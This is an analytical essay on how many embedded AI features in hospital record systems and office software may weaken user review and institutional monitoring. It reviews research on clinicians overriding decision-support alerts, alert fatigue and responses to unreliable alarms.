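# Many small AI features in institutional workflows and their effect on oversight

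## Embedded AI features, oversight and the argument that joins them

Embedded AI features are AI functions that software makers build into the programs people already use at work. For example, a doctor who opens a patient's chart sees a summary of the patient's history at the top, and an office worker who opens a long email thread sees a digest above the first message. An output is any single item that a feature shows to a user or adds to a record, such as a flag, a score, a summary, a draft or a suggested order.

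Someone using a chatbot in a separate window decides to ask it something, knows that an AI wrote the reply, and can close the window to stop using it. An embedded feature's output appears without a request when the user opens a chart or an email for some other reason, and the user may not know that AI produced it. Hospital technology chiefs mostly see this integration as the attraction. In *Opportunity and risk of embedded EHR AI* (2026), Muhammad Siddiqui of Reid Health in Indiana told the trade publication Becker's that AI outside the record system is "like having a capable assistant who sits outside the room". Siddiqui also warned that noisy or hard-to-govern AI can "quietly undermine trust".

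Health care offers the best-documented case, because most clinical work passes through one program, the electronic health record (EHR), which holds charts, orders and messages. Clinicians at Memorial Hermann, a hospital system in Houston, review test results in the inbox of an EHR made by the American company Epic. As they do so, Epic's assistant, Art, drafts a plain-language note to the patient, which the clinician can edit before sending. Memorial Hermann (2026) credits the feature with helping to write over 55,000 messages and saving an average of nine seconds on each, or roughly 140 hours in all, spread over a large workforce. The typical error is also small, such as a clumsy sentence or, occasionally, a reassurance that the result does not quite support. A feature is low-stakes if its typical error, considered on its own, does little harm.

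Other workplaces also have embedded AI features. A bank's payment system attaches a fraud score to each transfer, and an analyst sees it beside the customer's name. A code editor suggests the next few lines in grey as the programmer types. In offices, Gmail has offered summaries both on request and automatically. Users of the mobile app once had to tap a button to get a summary, according to Engadget's *The Gmail app can automatically summarize those long email threads*; now the summary appears as soon as a Workspace user opens a lengthy thread. Google (2025) kept the button for emails that do not get an automatic card.

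### How the features arrive

Some features come with a routine update. The company athenahealth sells an EHR to physician practices, which all run the same copy of the software, so new code "goes to everybody automatically", its chief executive, Bob Segert, says in Fierce Healthcare's *How athenahealth is approaching AI for physician practices as tech innovation accelerates*. The release described in athenahealth's *New athenaOne features arrive in Spring 2026 release* (2026) reached more than 170,000 clinicians this way. It included an AI-determined copay (the patient's share of the bill), a function that extracts patient details from plain-text documents, and one that moves spam faxes out of staff queues. Customers get notice and training material in advance, but no practice has to decide to adopt anything. In late 2025 athenahealth promised to include its AI note-taker in these updates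 at no additional cost, which also removes the purchase, one of the points when somebody would normally ask what a product does.

Default settings also spread AI tools. In June 2026 Microsoft told administrators that its Copilot app would install automatically on Windows computers with Microsoft 365 desktop programs unless they opted out. Windows Latest (2026) reported that the European Economic Area was exempt. This default puts the tool on more computers, but people see its outputs only if they open the app.

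Epic's customers have more say over which AI tools they use. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems begin activating Epic’s new features* describes Penn State Health deciding which of Epic's AI tools to switch on at launch and which to leave for later. But many such choices arrive at once. In Becker's Hospital Review's *A ‘blistering’ pace* (2026), Cherodeep Goswami of the Providence health system relayed Epic's statement that each quarterly update now brings more new capabilities than 18 months of work once did, more than six times the earlier rate. A manager at Mass General Brigham called the pace "literally impossible to keep up with".

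Whether a feature counts as embedded depends more on where the user encounters it than on who built it. HealthTech's *A Guide to Common AI Features for EHR Platforms* (2026) calls the line between native and bolt-on features fuzzy, since many "native" functions depend on outside companies. A flag that a radiologist sees inside the usual viewer is an embedded feature whether the viewer's vendor or another company built it.

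### How many there are

Epic holds 43.7% of the American market for EHRs in acute-care hospitals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). At Epic's users' meeting in August 2026, its chief executive, Judy Faulkner, offered customers 120 ready-made AI features and said that over 300 healthcare organisations were using its chart summaries. Hospitals can also adapt those features or build their own with Epic's new Agent Factory, and ECU Health has already built one that summarises patient transfer requests. In December 2025, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that it was developing more than 150 AI features and enhancements for the coming year.

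It is harder to find out what this looks like to one worker. The fullest account is *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the AI industry. It follows a hospital nurse named Susan through a twelve-hour night shift. An AI system has set her schedule. A virtual nurse sends an alert about a patient at risk of falling, and Susan later checks AI-written chart summaries and AI-generated orders for errors. By morning she has dealt with at least eight kinds of AI.

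Susan is a fictional character Wells and Park created as a composite of real nurses' experiences. They compiled their wider inventory of tools from focus groups and industry and news sources, then refined it with workshop feedback. The count of eight is therefore evidence that a nurse could plausibly encounter that many kinds of tool in one shift, but not of how often this happens. Some of the eight, such as the discharge "nurse" on a wall screen, are also hardly embedded in the way a chart summary is. However, Wells and Park left older point-scoring tools out of their inventory, so a count of all the automated output a nurse has to read would be higher.

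### Who can catch a mistake

User review and institutional monitoring are forms of oversight that catch different mistakes. User review is done by the person who receives an output and can correct or reject it. Institutional monitoring is done by the organisation, which lists its AI features, measures how they perform and can switch them off.

A doctor who has just examined a patient will notice if the drafted note names the wrong knee, and can fix it before it does any harm. No dashboard contains the information needed to catch that error. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out an allergy looks exactly like the summary of a patient who has none, and the reader has to check the chart to tell them apart. One reader also cannot tell from twenty outputs that a feature misses sepsis more often in one group of patients than in another. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce,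 Economou and Silcox, 2026), a white paper from Duke University's health-policy institute and its hospital system, also describes automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The paper calls human review a common safeguard but "not foolproof".

An institution can see patterns, such as accuracy that drifts over months, a vendor's update that changes the risk, or a feature that nobody knew was running. Joyce and colleagues recommend a searchable inventory of every clinical AI tool, with a named person accountable for each, and a plan for pausing a tool when its error measures cross a set threshold. None of these measures will find a single wrong sentence in one note, so the institution needs somebody to report it.

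This dependence matters most for low-stakes features. Joyce and colleagues suggest that hospitals may monitor lower-risk tools through simple user feedback, such as a thumbs-down button, and periodic reviews. This is a sensible way to save effort on any single feature, but the hospital then learns of errors largely from the users who notice them. If users stop reading closely, they will report fewer errors as well as correct fewer. Patients are unlikely to catch what users miss, since the white paper describes these tools as largely invisible to them, especially in the lower-risk categories.

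Some outputs get almost no user review. If athenahealth's fax filter misclassifies a laboratory report as an advertisement, the report leaves the staff queue, and only someone who audits the discarded faxes will find it.

### The argument in five premises

The argument that many harmless features can together weaken oversight has five premises, and different evidence would count against each.

1. *Outputs per user are multiplying.* A typical worker receives more AI outputs in a day than a year or two ago. Usage logs showing a flat count would tell against this. The count could stay flat because new features replace old ones, serve different staff, or take items out of the queue.

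2. *Attention per output falls as outputs multiply.* The working day has a fixed length, so unless features free as much time as their outputs need, each output gets less. The long record of clinicians overriding computer alerts is the main reason to expect this. Experiments in which people with more outputs check each one just as carefully would count against it, and so would evidence that attention follows a feature's reliability and hardly depends on the number of outputs.

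3. *Less attention means more errors get through.* This fails if people who skim still catch the errors that matter, or if the outputs are so accurate that closer reading would find little. Acceptance rates alone cannot decide it. Epic (2026) reports that Summit Health accepts 92% of AI-generated responses in requests for insurers' approval of medication without edits, which is what one would see with excellent drafts and also with inattentive reviewers.

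4. *The harms of low-stakes features add up or combine.* Adding up is a matter of volume. Combining happens when one feature's error becomes another's input, as when a wrong phrase in a drafted note passes into a later summary and then into a billing code. Together these make up cumulative risk, the total expected harm from all the features in use. Evidence that later steps reliably correct earlier errors would weaken the premise, as would a total that stayed small beside the errors the features prevent.

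5. *Institutions assess features singly and so do not see the total.* Joyce and colleagues warn against "fragmented, tool-by-tool oversight". UW Health in Wisconsin, according to Becker's Hospital Review, now keeps its most thorough review for truly new features and fast-tracks those that resemble ones it has approved. Hospitals that measured the combined load on their staff, or traced errors from one feature to the next, would be counterexamples, and surveys of how hospitals evaluate their AI bear on how common those are.

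Some parts of the argument could hold even if others fail. Small harms could add up across features even if every user read every output carefully. An institution that measured the total harm could tolerate a good deal of skimming, because it would see the errors accumulate and could switch off a feature.

### Whether outputs per user are multiplying

Most published figures don't measure AI outputs per user. Epic offers 120 features, for example, but a hospital may have turned on only a fraction of them, and a given nurse may encounter only a few of those.

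The best count of AI in use comes from a national survey of 2,203 American hospitals in 2025. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that 81% used AI of some kind and 77% used generative AI, the kind that writes text. They compared the 77% with 32% a year earlier, but the earlier study concerned generative AI integrated with the electronic health record (EHR). The closer comparison is probably the 61% of hospitals that had integrated it by 2025, which is still nearly double. Hospitals with any AI reported an average of 9.4 uses from a list of sixteen. Those with AI from their EHR vendor reported about 2.5 more uses than those without, after adjustment for size, ownership and other characteristics. This fits the idea that embedding AI makes it easy to adopt, though hospitals keen on AI may take more of it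 from every source.

In a hospital with nine uses of AI, each member of staff encounters only some of them. The sixteen uses on the list include image interpretation for radiologists, billing codes for coders, and chart summaries for nursing handoff. A hospital could therefore go from five uses to ten while each member of staff gained one. A single use, such as drafting messages to patients, can also produce dozens of outputs a day for one doctor.

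Usage totals are more relevant. In February 2026 Epic said that clinicians used its summaries more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times the figure for November 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's AI scribe goes live as EHR giant touts strong adoption*. But that growth could have come entirely from new users, with each clinician reading as many summaries as before. Those new users would still have gone from no summaries to some, so the total suggests that many people see more outputs, but it provides little evidence about clinicians who already had the summaries.

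Surveys of nurses measure individual use of AI, but not how many AI features each nurse encounters. *Nurses’ daily AI use doubles* (Twenter, 2026) reported that the share of nurses using AI daily had doubled to 32%. In McKinsey's *Ushering in the next era of frontline nursing with AI*, nearly 65% of more than 500 American nurses said they used more AI tools than a year before, although McKinsey still did not consider use widespread. Both results suggest that use is growing, as the premise requires. But they are hard to reconcile with a nurse who meets eight kinds of AI in a shift, since about two-thirds of nurses apparently do not use AI every day. This may be partly because nurses do not count AI they do not recognise. Joyce and colleagues list inconsistent awareness of AI within clinical workflows among the obstacles to safety reporting. If so, surveys will undercount embedded features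 in particular.

Some features also reduce the number of messages staff receive. Memorial Hermann says that patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about test results when clinicians started from Art's draft. Community Health Network, another Epic customer, reported 73% fewer billing-related messages in staff inboxes after it introduced an assistant that answers patients directly, according to Fierce Healthcare. These figures come from the vendor and its customers, but the mechanism is plausible. A draft reply also often replaces one the clinician would have written anyway, so the work shifts from writing to checking. This increases the number of AI outputs without increasing the number of tasks.

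The premise is probably true of clinicians at hospitals that have recently switched on several of these features, but the size of the increase is unknown. A direct measurement would not be hard to design. EHR systems already log what each user opens. A hospital could combine those logs with a record of what each feature displayed to count every AI output that reached one nurse on one shift, then repeat the count a year later.

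## What the clinical record shows about ignored alerts

Hospitals have kept logs like these for more than twenty years for an older kind of software, clinical decision support (CDS). CDS gives clinicians patient-specific warnings, reminders or advice while they work, such as when they prescribe drugs or open charts. Most of it applies fixed rules and involves no AI, but the premise about falling attention rests largely on how clinicians have responded to it.

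Clinicians dismiss about nine out of ten alerts of some kinds. The log entry is the same whether a doctor ignores a warning or reads it and disagrees, so the usual explanation, that clinicians get too many alerts and stop reading them, is much less certain than the dismissal rate.

### What an override can mean

An alert is an unrequested message from CDS. An interruptive alert blocks the screen until the user clicks something, while a passive alert is a line of text or a flag that the user can ignore. A user overrides an alert by dismissing it without following it, and the override is appropriate if it was the right decision for that patient.

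Suppose a doctor orders morphine for a patient with a broken hip, and the software warns of an opioid allergy. The doctor opens the allergy list and finds that the patient once felt sick after taking codeine. Nausea is a common side effect of opioids, not an allergy, so the doctor places the order and adds an anti-nausea drug. The log records an override, even though the doctor investigated the alert, made a sensible decision, and would have done the same if it had been the only alert that month.

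*High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts* (Topaz, Seger and colleagues, 2015) covers 342,338 such alerts from two Boston hospitals over ten years. By 2013, clinicians were overriding 89.7% of them. Of the recorded reactions, 38.2% did not involve the immune system, and many of those were stomach upsets.

Doctors can override most alerts even when they read every one carefully. If 10 of every 100 alerts deserve action, a doctor who judges every alert correctly will override 90, and a doctor who dismisses them all unread will override 100. To judge from an override rate near 90% how carefully doctors read alerts, we also need to know how many of the alerts deserved action.

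Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts, caused by exposure to too many alerts or too many useless ones. To demonstrate it, researchers have to show that responses got worse and that exposure to alerts caused the decline, but an override rate doesn't establish either one.

*Overriding drug safety alerts in CPOE*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, describes how doctors come to dismiss alerts in computerized physician order entry (CPOE), the software they use to order drugs. A doctor may not read the alert, may misunderstand it, or may understand it but click the wrong option. The doctor may also override it on purpose, because the drug's benefits outweigh its risks or because the patient has tolerated it before. The review treats only unjustified overrides as a problem, and notes that obeying an alert can be a mistake if the doctor cancels a drug the patient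 needs.

### How often clinicians override alerts

The override rate that researchers quote most often, 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, comes from the same review. Van der Sijs and colleagues searched the literature up to the end of 2004 and found seventeen publications on the subject, only nine of which gave numbers. The range is the spread of results from a handful of hospitals and clinics, not an estimate of the typical rate. It also leaves out the most serious overdose warnings. Doctors at one teaching hospital overrode 27% of those warnings, compared with 93% of low-level interaction warnings. A gap that wide would be unlikely if they had stopped reading alerts altogether.

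Later reviews covered more studies and found a similar range of override rates. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 articles with rates from 46.2% to 96.2%. Two reviews give pooled averages for drug interaction alerts, which warn that two medicines may be dangerous together. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) reports an average of 90% (95% confidence interval 85% to 95%) from 16 articles. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, reviewed 44 studies and reported a pooled average of 79.8%.

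The underlying studies differ widely, as the ten-point gap between the two averages suggests. The rates in the O'Sullivan review run from 55.4% to 95.7%. In the 2024 analysis, an estimated 100% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. Because of this variation, a hospital can't learn its own rate from either average.

Some of the variation comes from how researchers count overrides. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, studied passive medication alerts in the emergency department of the Samsung Medical Center in Seoul. An earlier study by the same group, using only log data, had found an override rate of 61.9%. When Park and colleagues read the patients' records, they noticed that doctors often removed an order after an alert and then placed the same order again. When they counted any identical order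 within 48 hours as an override, the rate was 92.9%. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the hospital had changed its supplier of alert rules between the studies and the later sample came from alerts that doctors often overrode. Still, many of the alerts logged as accepted had in fact been overridden.

### How many overrides are right

The Seoul study is also a source for the claim that doctors are right to override most alerts. The emergency department's software produced 39,286 alerts in eleven months. Park and colleagues picked the twenty medication alerts that doctors frequently overrode, left out drug interactions and alerts that would be hard to judge, and drew a sample of 382 cases. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse reviewed the records and judged 28 of the alerts (7.3%) clinically appropriate.

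Park and colleagues chose often-overridden alerts at one hospital because they expected these to be less relevant, so the 7.3% figure doesn't represent the share of all alerts that are worth having. The panel considered 340 of the 355 overrides justified, but in the other 15 cases the doctor should have followed the alert. Doctors therefore overrode more than half of the 28 valid alerts.

The doctors were nearly always right, but they missed 15 of the 28 valid alerts. They followed the other 13 and at most 14 of the 354 remaining alerts, which suggests that they could tell valid alerts from the rest to some extent. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the panel counted an alert as relevant only if it suited the patient's condition and helped the doctor to prescribe. An alert may therefore have counted as irrelevant partly because the doctor didn't use it.

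Overrides look less justified for other kinds of alert. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, by Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), examined drug interaction alerts in primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings, and clinicians accepted 40% of the rest, a high share compared with other studies. Slight and colleagues reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians with the highest override rates. Of these 496 overrides, 68.2% were appropriate. The other 158 put patients at risk of harms including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage, and serotonin syndrome, a toxic reaction to certain combinations of drugs. Because the review covered only the clinicians who overrode alerts most often, the average clinician may have done better.

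Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, the share of appropriate overrides ran from 29.4% to 100%. It depended heavily on the type of alert:

| Type of alert | Share of overrides that reviewers judged appropriate |
|---|---|
| Drug allergy | 63.4% to 100% |
| Dose | 43.9% to 88.8% |
| Kidney function | 27% to 87.5% |
| Drugs risky for older patients | 14.3% to 57% |
| Drug interaction | 0% to 95% |

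The range for drug interactions is so wide that it supports almost any view. Some of the variation must come from real differences between hospitals' alerts, and some from differences in reviewers' standards. A reviewer who accepts "will monitor", one of the most common reasons doctors enter, will approve many more overrides than one who checks whether anybody monitored the patient.

Harm is less common than error when clinicians override alerts. Van der Sijs and colleagues found three studies that followed up overridden alerts, with adverse events in 2.3%, 2.5% and 6% of cases. Two of the studies measured how often overrides led to preventable adverse events. The rate was 0.8% in one and zero in the other. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a broad review of patient-safety practices, found moderately strong evidence that ordering systems with medication-related CDS reduce medication errors, even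 though clinicians override most of the alerts.

### Overload against desensitization

Researchers have offered two main explanations of alert fatigue. The first is cognitive overload, in which users have too little time and attention to tell useful alerts from useless ones. The second is desensitization, in which users respond less to an alert because they have seen it many times. Both may be true, but a hospital would address overload by removing useless alerts or lightening the work, and desensitization by retiring old alerts or changing how they look.

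*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) is the most direct attempt to test the two against each other. It uses three and a half years of records from a network of community health centres in and around New York City, covering 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners). These clinicians had received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and drug allergies.

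If overload leads clinicians to ignore alerts, those with more visits, sicker patients, more alerts per visit and more uninformative alerts should accept a smaller share. Ancker and colleagues could not read more than a million alerts to see which were uninformative, so they counted repeats, meaning alerts that the same clinician received about the same patient in the same year. Repeats made up 26% of reminders and 32% of drug alerts for a typical clinician (the paper's abstract swaps the two figures).

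The typical clinician accepted about 19% of reminders. For each factor, Ancker and colleagues estimated a ratio of acceptance rates, holding the other factors constant. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and 0.70 means acceptance is 30% lower.

| Difference between clinicians | Ratio of reminder acceptance rates | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| One more reminder per visit | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
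| Repeats higher by five percentage points | 0.90 | 0.86 to 0.95 |
| One more condition per patient, on average | 0.49 | 0.23 to 1.03 |
| 100 more visits a year | 1.01 | 1.00 to 1.02 |
| One more drug alert per visit | 1.91 | 1.39 to 2.64 |

The 30% is a relative fall. If a clinician who averages three reminders per visit accepts 25% of them, the model predicts that one who averages four will accept 17.5%. The first clinician then acts on 0.75 reminders per visit and the second on 0.70, so the number acted on barely changes. This pattern would appear if clinicians had a fixed amount of attention for each visit, but also if each patient needed about the same amount done and the additional reminders were unnecessary.

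Clinicians' workload made no difference to how often they ignored alerts, which is the clearest evidence against the overload hypothesis as Ancker and colleagues defined it. However, they measured workload crudely, by visits per year, which does not show how rushed a clinician is. Someone who works two packed days a week has few visits a year but little time for each. The records also contained no data on interruptions or time pressure.

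To test desensitization, Ancker and colleagues tracked 46 clinicians' monthly acceptance rates for the six reminders that the network had introduced during the study and kept running for at least six months. If people tire of an alert, acceptance should peak early and then drop. Only a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65 followed that pattern, and its decline probably had more to do with the season, because patients who come in late in the winter have often had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then fell slowly. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

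Six reminders is a small sample. Each clinician was also already receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, and if they had grown used to reminders in general before the study began, they would have been less responsive to a new one from its first day. The results are evidence against a steady decline in response to each particular alert, but they can't rule out a decline in response to alerts in general.

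Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, so acceptance could hardly fall further, whatever the cause. Nurse practitioners were over four times as likely to accept one as physicians working in the same clinics with the same software. Ancker and colleagues suggest this may be because nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology.

### Why differences between clinicians do not show cause

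In the last row of the table, clinicians who received one more drug alert per visit accepted reminders at nearly twice the rate. This is hard to explain by overload, because if more alerts used up attention, those clinicians should have accepted fewer reminders. Clinicians who received more reminders also accepted somewhat more of their drug alerts.

Ancker and colleagues think an unmeasured factor may be responsible. For instance, clinicians whose patients take many medicines will see more drug alerts, and those patients may also need more of the care that the reminders recommend. This is plausible, but if unmeasured differences between patients can raise acceptance by 91%, they could also account for some or all of the 30% fall that supports the hypothesis.

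The difficulty comes from the design, in which Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another using each clinician's average rates. Nobody assigned the reminders at random, and the clinicians who received many of them also had different patients, for whom the reminders may have been less suitable. For example, a clinician treating someone for advanced cancer may rightly not act on a reminder about cholesterol.

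Ignoring reminders may also cause clinicians to receive more of them. If a reminder about an overdue test returns at each visit until somebody orders the test, a clinician who ignores reminders will accumulate more of them, and more repeats, than a colleague who deals with them the first time. The data would then link high reminder counts to low acceptance, even though the low acceptance came first. When reminders were repeated, clinicians who had overridden the first instance overrode 88% of the later ones, compared with 52% for those who had accepted it. A settled view of the patient could explain these figures at least as well as fatigue from repetition.

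In prescribing data, overrides with an innocent explanation can easily look like the result of fatigue. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice*, a 2025 study, examined alerts that use a patient's genetic test results to warn about common painkillers. Each additional alert made an override more likely, but the software also showed the alert at refills, when the clinician often knew that the patient was taking the drug without trouble. In *Overrides of medication alerts in ambulatory care*, Isaac, Weissman and colleagues (2009) found that the odds of accepting an interaction alert were 97% lower if the patient had already received the drug.

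### Evidence on volume from other designs

A better test would follow the same doctors as their alert load changes. Murad, Tsugawa and colleagues came close to this in *Distinct components of alert fatigue in physicians’ responses* (2022), a study at the University of California, Los Angeles health system. They studied a single passive alert that appeared when a patient's questionnaire indicated at least mild depression. The alert offered buttons for recording a diagnosis, opening guidance, or confirming that the doctor had started treatment or made a referral, and a click on any of them counted as a response. It appeared in 55,649 visits to 418 physicians over 41 months.

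Murad and colleagues divided the visits into four equal groups by how many non-medication alerts the doctor had seen in the previous 90 days. After they adjusted for doctor and patient characteristics, the response rate was 39% in the group with the fewest alerts (under 125), 42% in the second, 32% in the third, and 20% in the fourth (more than 720). The number of other alerts in the same visit mattered less, with a response rate of 35% when there were none and 30% when there were three or more.

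The alert was the same throughout, so a worse mix of alerts in the busier groups does not explain these results. The results also hardly changed when Murad and colleagues used a model that removes stable differences between doctors, in effect comparing each doctor with themselves at other times. This answers much of the objection to comparisons between clinicians. It is the best evidence in the clinical record that the number of alerts a person has seen affects how they respond to the next one.

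In June 2019 the average number of other alerts per visit doubled, from 0.6 to 1.2, and responses to the depression alert then declined over many months. The additional alerts may not have caused the decline, because the depression alert was also getting older and the model did not adjust for the date. Doctors who were simply tired of that one alert, as the desensitization explanation predicts, would have produced a similar decline. The pandemic is another possible factor, although the decline began before it. A missing click also doesn't mean that a doctor ignored the patient's depression, since the doctor could treat it without touching the alert. Doctors responded more often when the patient's depression score was higher, so at least some of them were still paying attention to the alert's contents.

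Other studies found no link between alert volume and override rates. Van der Sijs and colleagues saw none when they compared hospitals with many alerts per order and hospitals with few, though they cautioned that they had few studies to compare. *Drug interaction alert override rates in the Meaningful Use era* (Bryant, Fletcher and Payne, 2014) examined 461 physicians in a teaching hospital system over four days. The physicians overrode 93% of 2,455 interaction and allergy alerts. The number of alerts each physician received explained only 3% of the variation in override rates, an amount that chance could produce.

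The study did little to test heavy exposure, since each physician saw an average of only 1.3 of these alerts a day. Four days is also too short for most individual override rates to mean much. But physicians still overrode nearly all of the alerts, so a very high override rate does not require a large number of drug alerts. The simpler explanation is that they found most of the alerts unhelpful. Experiments can show better than hospital logs how the reliability of outputs, as distinct from their number, affects the attention people give them.

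Two studies used measures closer to attention than whether a clinician clicked past an alert. In *Public health communications and alert fatigue*, Baseman, Revere and colleagues (2013) sent public health messages to clinicians and later asked what they remembered. Each additional message per week reduced the odds of recalling a given message by 41%. In the other study, which Ancker and colleagues describe, experts reviewed overrides of interaction alerts to identify inappropriate ones. Only the number of non-critical alerts that had arrived at the same time was associated with inappropriate overrides. Both results favour overload as an explanation for ignored alerts, and neither depends on treating every override as a failure.

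### An alert that people did tire of

The strongest evidence for desensitization comes from an unusual kind of alert, one that flagged patients who might be eligible for a clinical trial. Embi and Leonard (2012), in *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts*, followed 178 physicians for 36 weeks and found that their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35%.

Ancker and colleagues report this decline as 2.7% per week. The original paper's abstract gives it per "time period", and *Study*, a news account of the research in Health Data Management, gives that period as two weeks. The arithmetic also supports two weeks, since a rate of 50% that fell by 2.7% of its value every two weeks would reach about 31% after 36 weeks, while one that fell by 2.7% every week would reach 19%. Response to the alert therefore declined about half as fast as later papers report,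 and according to Health Data Management it eventually levelled off.

The physicians' referrals of patients to the trial fell much further, from about 33% to 9%. Fatigue could explain this drop, but the physicians may instead have learned who qualified, or may have already raised the trial with most of their suitable patients and been seeing the same people again. All 178 physicians randomised to receive the alerts received them for the whole period, so the decline is a before-and-after comparison, with no group that had less exposure.

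Clinicians responded less to this alert over time but not to most of Ancker's six reminders, probably because the alerts served different purposes. Each time clinicians act on a trial-recruitment alert, they do the same favour for a researcher, and the patient in the room may gain nothing from it, whereas a reminder that a diabetic patient is due for a blood test concerns that patient's care. If this explanation is right, how quickly people tire of an alert depends on what it offers them, and neither study can be used to estimate a general rate of decline for other kinds of output.

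Doctors describe both growing used to alerts and being worn out by them. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. One said that alerts had become "just part of the furniture", and another compared dismissing them to a game of whack-a-mole. Some had started reading alerts again after making a mistake, then slipped back into clicking through them. Others found alerts tiring because working out what each one meant took so much effort. Several also said that they could recognise an alert at a glance, dismiss it at once and still find it a useful prompt, but in a log these dismissals would look the same as those caused by fatigue.

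### The measurement problem

Researchers often invoke alert fatigue but seldom define it in a way that anyone could measure. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support* (2026), Ray, Wilson and colleagues looked for definitions in 22 systematic reviews of computer alerts, expecting the reviews to state the field's standard measures. Only one gave an explicit measure of alert fatigue. It used the number of alerts as a stand-in, which assumes, rather than tests, that more alerts mean more fatigue. Twelve reviews reported how many alerts the software had produced and ten reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate. Ray and colleagues did not check the individual studies behind the reviews, some of which may have done better.

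The lack of a definition can lead hospitals to choose the wrong remedy. Ray and colleagues discuss a study in which drug interaction alerts had the most inappropriate overrides of any type, but not the most overrides overall. General fatigue should raise override rates similarly for every type of alert, so a problem confined to one type suggests that clinicians misjudge that risk or that the alert explains it badly. A hospital that assumed fatigue and cut back its interaction alerts could remove warnings that patients need, when explaining the danger more clearly would have worked better.

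Ray and colleagues propose to measure alert fatigue as a sustained, statistically significant fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after controlling for other influences on how people respond. This improves on override rates because it accounts for whether the response was right and looks for a change over time, which the idea of fatigue implies. They present this measure as a hypothesis that still needs testing. A hospital would have to establish the baseline before fatigue set in, which is still possible for new AI features but not for alerts that have been running for a decade.

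The overall rate of appropriate responses also has a weakness, which is visible in the Seoul figures. Park and colleagues found that doctors responded appropriately to 92.4% of the alerts. If the doctors had ignored all 382 alerts without reading them, they would have been right in the 354 cases where the alert was irrelevant, or 92.7%. When most alerts are irrelevant, the rate barely distinguishes doctors who read them carefully from doctors who ignore them all. It could even rise while doctors pay much less attention, if the share of irrelevant alerts also rises.

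The remedy is to count responses to valid alerts separately. In Seoul, doctors followed 13 of the 28 valid alerts, and that number would fall if they stopped reading alerts. But valid alerts are rare, and nobody knows in advance which they are. Park's panel had to review 382 cases to find those 28, and its members agreed only moderately about which alerts were valid.

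## How attention per output depends on number and reliability

Valid alerts are rare mainly because the problems they warn about are rare. If few patients have a problem, most alerts about it will be false, even when the system is accurate.

### Why most alerts about rare problems are false

Suppose a feature looks for a condition that 1% of patients have. It flags 90% of the patients who have the condition (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of those who don't (its specificity). Among 1,000 patients, 10 have the condition and the feature flags 9 of them. It also flags 10% of the other 990, which adds 99 false alerts. Only 9 of the 108 alerts (8.3%) are correct.

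This share is the feature's positive predictive value, and it depends on both the feature's accuracy and how common the problem is. On a ward where 20% of patients have the condition, the same feature would produce 180 true alerts and 80 false ones per 1,000 patients, so 69% would be correct. A hospital therefore can't assume that a figure measured on other patients will hold for its own. Improving the feature helps, but the improvement has to be large. At 1% prevalence and the same sensitivity, specificity would have to rise from 90% to about 99.1% for half the alerts to be correct.

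### How people respond to unreliable alarms

Users seldom know a system's sensitivity or specificity, but they learn from experience how often its alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 undergraduates a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching.

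Probability matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If 25% of alarms are true, a student who responds to a random quarter of them makes the right decision 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while one who ignores every alarm is right 75% of the time. But ignoring every alarm also means missing every real problem, so it is a poor strategy too if misses do much more harm than false alarms.

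*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) reports four experiments with 256 participants in a simulated chemical plant. An alarm system marked each container as faulty (red light) or fine (green light), and participants decided whether to send it for rework while doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. The system always flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only how often containers were faulty, so that between 10% and 90% of alarms were correct, depending on the group.

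In the first experiment, participants had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were correct 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, while those whose alarms were correct 70% or 90% of the time responded to almost all. The average response rates resembled probability matching, but individuals differed widely. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were correct half the time or less, 16 ignored more than nine in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to almost all.

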